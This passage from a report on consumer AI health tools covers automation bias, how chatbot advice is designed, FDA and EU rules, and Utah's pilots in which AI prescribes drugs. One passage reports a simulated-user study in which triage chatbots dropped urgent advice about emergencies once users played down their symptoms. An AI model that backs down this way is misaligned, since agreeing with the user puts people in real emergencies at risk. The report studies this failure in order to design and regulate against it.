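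The higher figures for the chat do not show that it was more persuasive, because users chose their version and 31% of those who finished the chat answered the survey, compared with 6% of those who finished the questionnaire. Marecka and colleagues work for Infermedica, which runs the site.

Chatbots also need to maintain urgent advice throughout a conversation. In *SIM-UT* (2026), a test with simulated users, triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child, but backed away from their urgent advice when the user played down the symptoms without adding any medical facts. The paper argues that user ratings are unlikely to reveal this failure, because people tend to like being agreed with.

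A hard stop in a consumer tool could keep the urgent message on the screen until the user entered new medical information. It would need testing first, because the hard stop in Philadelphia delayed treatment that some patients needed.

### When users reject accurate advice

Most of these designs try to stop people from following wrong advice, but people also reject good advice. Raghunath, Thies and Jain studied this problem in urban India, where doctors often prescribe antibiotics and injections that guidelines advise against (*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, 2026).

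In one study, 100 adults on a large campus in Bangalore saw pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. In each pair, both chatbots made the same correct diagnosis, but one followed the guidelines, for example by advising rest and fluids for the cold, while the other prescribed an unnecessary treatment such as an antibiotic.

Overall, 54% preferred the chatbot that overprescribed, which is not significantly different from an even split. But 72% of people who had not gone beyond grade 12 preferred it, compared with 36% of those with a degree. Several participants saw rest as no treatment at all. One said "action is better than doing nothing", and another thought a chatbot that began by saying no medicine was needed seemed like a scam.

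The researchers then added a short explanation to the guideline-based advice and showed the conversations to another 100 people on the same campus. For the cold, the explanation was that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. For the toddler, it was that a drug could stop the diarrhoea quickly but was not recommended for children under two. This time, 85% preferred the guideline-based chatbot.

The change is large for such a short explanation, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. Participants were also judging someone else's illness. A few still preferred the shorter advice because it sounded more like their own doctor.

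A bigger concern is that an explanation might make wrong advice just as persuasive as correct advice. Raghunath and colleagues included explanations only with the correct advice, so people may have favoured whichever chatbot gave a reason. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study usually accepted wrong answers when the citations seemed to support them. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided, but few lay people can easily check a medical explanation.

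### Clinical designs and their consumer counterparts

In the table, direct evidence means that researchers compared lay people's choices about health advice with and without the design. Indirect evidence comes from other tasks or outcomes, such as trust. Absent means that we know of no published test with lay users.

| Clinical design | Consumer counterpart | Evidence from lay users |
|---|---|---|
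| Severity tiers | Urgent messages that look different from routine cautions | Absent |
| Hard stop | An urgent message that stays until the user gives new medical facts | Absent |
| Non-interruptive alert | A standing disclaimer | Indirect, with mixed effects on stated intentions |
| Training and warnings about automation bias | Risk cards or short tutorials | Indirect, with lower trust after the cards and better conversations after the tutorials |
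| Filtering by patient | Clarifying questions before the answer | Indirect, from users' opinions and the accuracy of the AI's list |
| Patient's data shown in the alert | A reason that addresses what the user expects | Direct, from one study in India with invented cases |
| Written justification | Recording one's own answer first | Indirect, from a nutrition task |
| Suggested orders | A button that books the test or appointment | Absent |
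| Routing to pharmacists | Passing risky questions to a nurse or pharmacist | Absent |

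## Who checks consumer AI health tools, and how does that compare with hospitals?

In the United States, no outside body routinely checks the health advice that general-purpose AI assistants give. The company that makes an assistant tests it, decides when to change it and holds most of the evidence about its mistakes. In hospitals, pharmacists, nurses and alert committees share this work, though they often find problems late. Federal regulators are still deciding how to treat AI that gives medical advice, while Utah has begun supervised trials in which AI prescribes drugs.

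### When decision support counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support from that definition. The agency's current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

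- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA lists drug interaction warnings for clinicians as an example of exempt software. The warfarin alert in the hospital case would therefore probably need no federal review, and the hospital's own committee would be the main check on it. A sepsis alarm, however, is a device because it gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision.

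Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers fails the third condition, so it is a device even if it explains its recommendations well. One of the FDA's examples is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from their meals and blood sugar.

The guidance discusses automation bias, including commission and omission errors. The FDA says the bias increases in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information, so it does not exempt software for urgent decisions. The pathology experiment gives this reasoning some support, though the effect of time pressure was small.

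The fourth condition assumes that a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation will not rely on it too heavily. But the physicians in Chanda's study usually abandoned a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, so access to the reasoning does not fully protect even the professionals Congress had in mind.

The FDA loosened some of these rules in January 2026. It used to consider automation bias and time pressure when deciding whether software merely supported a professional's decision, which is the third condition. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency removed its discussion of these factors, which gives developers more ways to avoid device rules. The National Law Review notes that the FDA now considers both under the fourth condition instead. The agency also said it would not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that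 gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

### How the FDA treats general-purpose assistants

US law is stricter about software that advises patients than about software that advises doctors, but the FDA can choose not to enforce device rules against products it considers low-risk. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), the FDA described such a policy for certain low-risk patient and caregiver tools in an early draft of its guidance on decision support software, but dropped it from the final version in 2022. The agency now refers developers of patient tools to its general policies on apps and wellness products.

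Wellness products have a separate exemption. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle can fall outside the device definition. In January 2026 the FDA also extended its lenient policy to wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) describes the conditions, including that people use the readings only for wellness and not in place of an authorised device.

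An AI assistant is hard to place on either side of this line. A person might ask it for a walking plan, mention that walking makes their chest hurt, and then ask whether to worry. The first request is about wellness and the last is about triage, but both come in one conversation with one product. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. OpenAI has said its health features are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but many people use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms.

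In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The paper did not explain which functions count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The news site MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most do not use generative AI.

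The paper does suggest how the FDA might assess tools that it does regulate. Risk would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. A program that estimates someone's long-term risk of heart disease would rank lower than one that tells a patient to go to the emergency department. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists other factors that the agency is considering:

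- Patients may be less able than professionals to judge whether an output is reliable.
- A conversation may begin with general information and become more directive.
- A tool that decides when someone needs care can cause harm by being too cautious as well as by not being cautious enough.

These concerns match the evidence on lay users better than the proposed tests do. The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment, modelled on how doctors qualify, that would combine benchmarks with some confirmation in clinical conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software runs on real cases but its output does not affect anyone's care. That would measure the quality of the advice but not what people do with it. In the Oxford study, models did well on the same cases in which their users did badly, so a tool could pass a shadow test without helping its users. The FDA is also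 considering prospective studies, but does not think every product would need one.

The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is released if the product is monitored more closely afterwards, for example through repeated benchmarks and clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs. This makes sense for software that changes often, as long as someone can find out what happened to users.

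FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance, so its ideas are not yet policy. It leaves open whether they would need new legal powers. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance came several years later.

### Automation bias in European law

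Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically, which the Act calls automation bias.

High-risk systems include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an independent body to assess the device. The rules for these products were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. Article 14 therefore does not yet apply to AI medical devices. The Act lists emergency patient triage systems as a separate high-risk use with an earlier start date.

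Even when it applies, Article 14 will do little for someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom at home. It relies on an organisation, such as a hospital, to assign trained people to oversee the system, and the Act does not impose such duties on people who use AI for personal purposes. A general-purpose assistant whose maker does not intend it for medical use may also fall outside the high-risk category.

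Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection, since Lyell's medical students followed most false alerts despite a warning to double-check.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than federal regulators in letting AI act on its own, but that AI gets closer supervision than general-purpose assistants do. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend or adjust a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service costs from $4.99 a month.

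The AI can prescribe only a few low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says it cannot prescribe oral drugs, including isotretinoin, or any controlled substance. Hard stops block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne or a medical reason to avoid the drugs. Like the interaction check in the hospital, these rules depend on accurate information, so they may not block or refer a patient who does not know she is pregnant.

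Oversight loosens in three stages, although the published accounts differ:

| Stage | Bruce's account of the Nolla pilot | The state office's account |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription |
| **2** | A physician reviews decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient | Physicians review decisions weekly, after they have gone out |
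| **3** | A physician checks a weekly sample | Physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10% |

According to the state, a company can apply for the second stage only after the AI and physicians have agreed in at least 95% of cases, with no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". Requiring evidence is better than advancing on a set date, but these numbers give limited assurance about rare errors. If physicians find no dangerous prescriptions among the first 100, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 without one, it could be as high as 0.6%, or six in every 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for drugs such as warfarin.

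The last stage would detect rare errors slowly. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and one was dangerous, a 10% sample would include a dangerous prescription about once every ten months, and the physician would still have to recognise it. The pilot therefore also depends on patients and pharmacists to report problems.

Automation bias may inflate the agreement rate. Physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may approve it too readily, which would make the AI appear more accurate than it is. The state requires two independent reviewers at first, but its description doesn't make clear whether they decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. If they do, the 95% threshold would be much more informative.

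#### Results so far

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI is now prescribing for some patients, but no results from the acne pilot appear to be public. An older Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has produced some early findings. Each renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

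In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of that pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Hooper Lundy, a health law firm, reports that the state refused to suspend the pilot and described the system as "operating safely at the standard of care". The risk to patients from the reported incidents ranged from none to minor-to-moderate.

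These results are mildly reassuring about the AI's recommendations. They are weaker evidence of how safe the AI would be without a physician, because a physician was there to catch its mistakes. Renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen is also easier than making a diagnosis.

The state later tightened the agreement. The AI originally qualified for less supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 within each group of drugs. Under the old rule, it could have qualified by renewing blood pressure pills and then renewed psychiatric drugs with less supervision. The state also removed two drugs from the permitted list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The medical board now has a working group that reviews new proposals.

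#### Liability and disclosure in Utah

Every prescription in the Utah pilots carries a licensed physician's name, and patients can still sue for malpractice. The companies must either insure against the AI's errors or set aside their own funds to cover them, and they may not broadly disclaim responsibility for medical harm.

Since 2024, Utah law has also required that people be told when they are dealing with AI in a regulated occupation. A 2025 law extended disclosure to consumer transactions and confirmed that companies are liable when their use of AI breaks consumer protection law. Disclosure respects people's right to know, but it probably does little to prevent over-reliance, since an AI label lowered trust only slightly in experiments by Reis and colleagues.

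### What companies say and what outsiders can check

OpenAI says that physicians test its models extensively and that it keeps improving them. Outsiders can check some of the results by sending the assistant test cases, as the Mount Sinai team did without access to the company's data.

Outside tests have two main limits. One is that the product may change before researchers publish, as happened with the Mount Sinai test.

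Test cases also cannot show how often real users get bad advice or what they do next. Only the company can search real conversations on a large scale, and even it seldom learns what happened to the person afterwards. A hospital can compare an overridden alert with the patient's later blood tests, but a person whom an assistant tells to rest at home may never send it another message about the problem. Connected medical records could provide some of the missing information for people who agree to share them, but a company would still have to look for harm and publish what it found.

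In the Utah pilots, companies must report monthly on measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, and state officials audit the main figures. The agreements are public, so anyone can see what a company has to report. The state also publishes an annual report to the legislature, but it gives outsiders less detail than the monthly data would.

### Hospitals and consumer tools compared

| Function | Hospital decision support | General-purpose assistant | Utah acne pilot |
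|---|---|---|---|
| **Approves it before launch** | In many hospitals, a committee | The company | The state, after outside clinicians review it |
| **Sees errors** | Clinicians, pharmacists, nurses and anyone who studies the logs | The company in part, and occasionally researchers | Reviewing physicians, auditors and pharmacists |
| **Can withdraw a feature** | The hospital or the software's vendor | The company | The company or the state |
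| **Reports harm** | Staff, through incident reports | The user, if they connect the harm to the advice | The company, within 24 hours if it is severe |
| **Answers for harm** | The clinician and the hospital | Unsettled, with lawsuits in progress | The supervising physician and the company |

Hospitals do not perform all of these functions well, as the two overdoses and the broken alert rules showed. But a hospital has several people who can notice a problem independently of the software's maker, and some of them see the patient in person.

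A company that runs an assistant can correct a fault for every user at once, whereas hospitals may each have to repair the same error. However, a bad update can also reach every user at once. The company could reduce this risk by testing each update on the same set of emergency cases before release and publishing the results. Hospitals can test their rules in a similar way with an invented patient.

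Utah's rule for severe events is stricter than either arrangement. A severe injury or critical system failure must trigger an immediate pause, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. A general-purpose assistant has no equivalent reviewers.

The comparison also shows that riskier uses don't always get more oversight. Utah has kept emergency care out of its pilots because a wrong answer could do serious and lasting harm. Yet anyone in Utah can ask a chatbot whether their chest pain is an emergency, with no physician checking the answer. Prescribing acne cream gets more oversight because state law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, while giving information is largely unrestricted.

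### How strict should oversight be?

People who favour stricter oversight argue that lay users are the least able to notice a mistake and the least likely to have someone else catch it. A warning to check with a doctor leaves the checking to the user. Medical groups have made a similar argument about AI devices in general. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The groups have an interest in reducing doctors' liability, but their argument applies even more strongly to patients, who cannot audit a model.

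The main objection to strict rules is that they could take help away from people who have no good alternative. Some people in KFF's poll said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason they turned to AI. The FDA has recognised that AI could expand access to mental health care in underserved and rural areas, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too lenient could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents companies that make these tools, but it supports assessing the tools by their independence and the harm they could cause.

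How much people would lose without a chatbot depends on what they would do instead. In the Oxford study, people without a chatbot did at least as well as those with one, so losing access would have harmed them little. But the study tested 2024 models with British adults, who could turn to the National Health Service's website. Someone who gets a clear explanation of a lab result from a chatbot and has no doctor to ask could lose more.

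Restrictions might also send people to worse tools. Anyone can download some models, including the two least safe in Kouzy's study, and run them without a company's safeguards. If the leading assistants refused to discuss symptoms, some people would probably turn to models like these.

Poor access to care also strengthens the case for oversight. People who cannot afford to see a doctor may act on an assistant's advice alone, without the chance a regular patient has to find out that it was wrong. Over-triage is also a problem for them, because advice to see a doctor is of little use if they cannot pay for a visit.

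A regulator could oversee consumer AI health tools without approving every answer before release. It could leave general health information alone and concentrate on advice about whether someone needs urgent care or should change a drug. For those functions, it could require companies to test the tools with lay users, report serious harm and let outside researchers examine samples of de-identified conversations. These duties would cost companies money, but people could keep using the assistant while the evidence came in. Utah adds a further protection in its pilots, where patients can request a free telehealth consultation with a physician at any hour. Offering this would be far more expensive for a service with hundreds of millions of users than for a small acne pilot.
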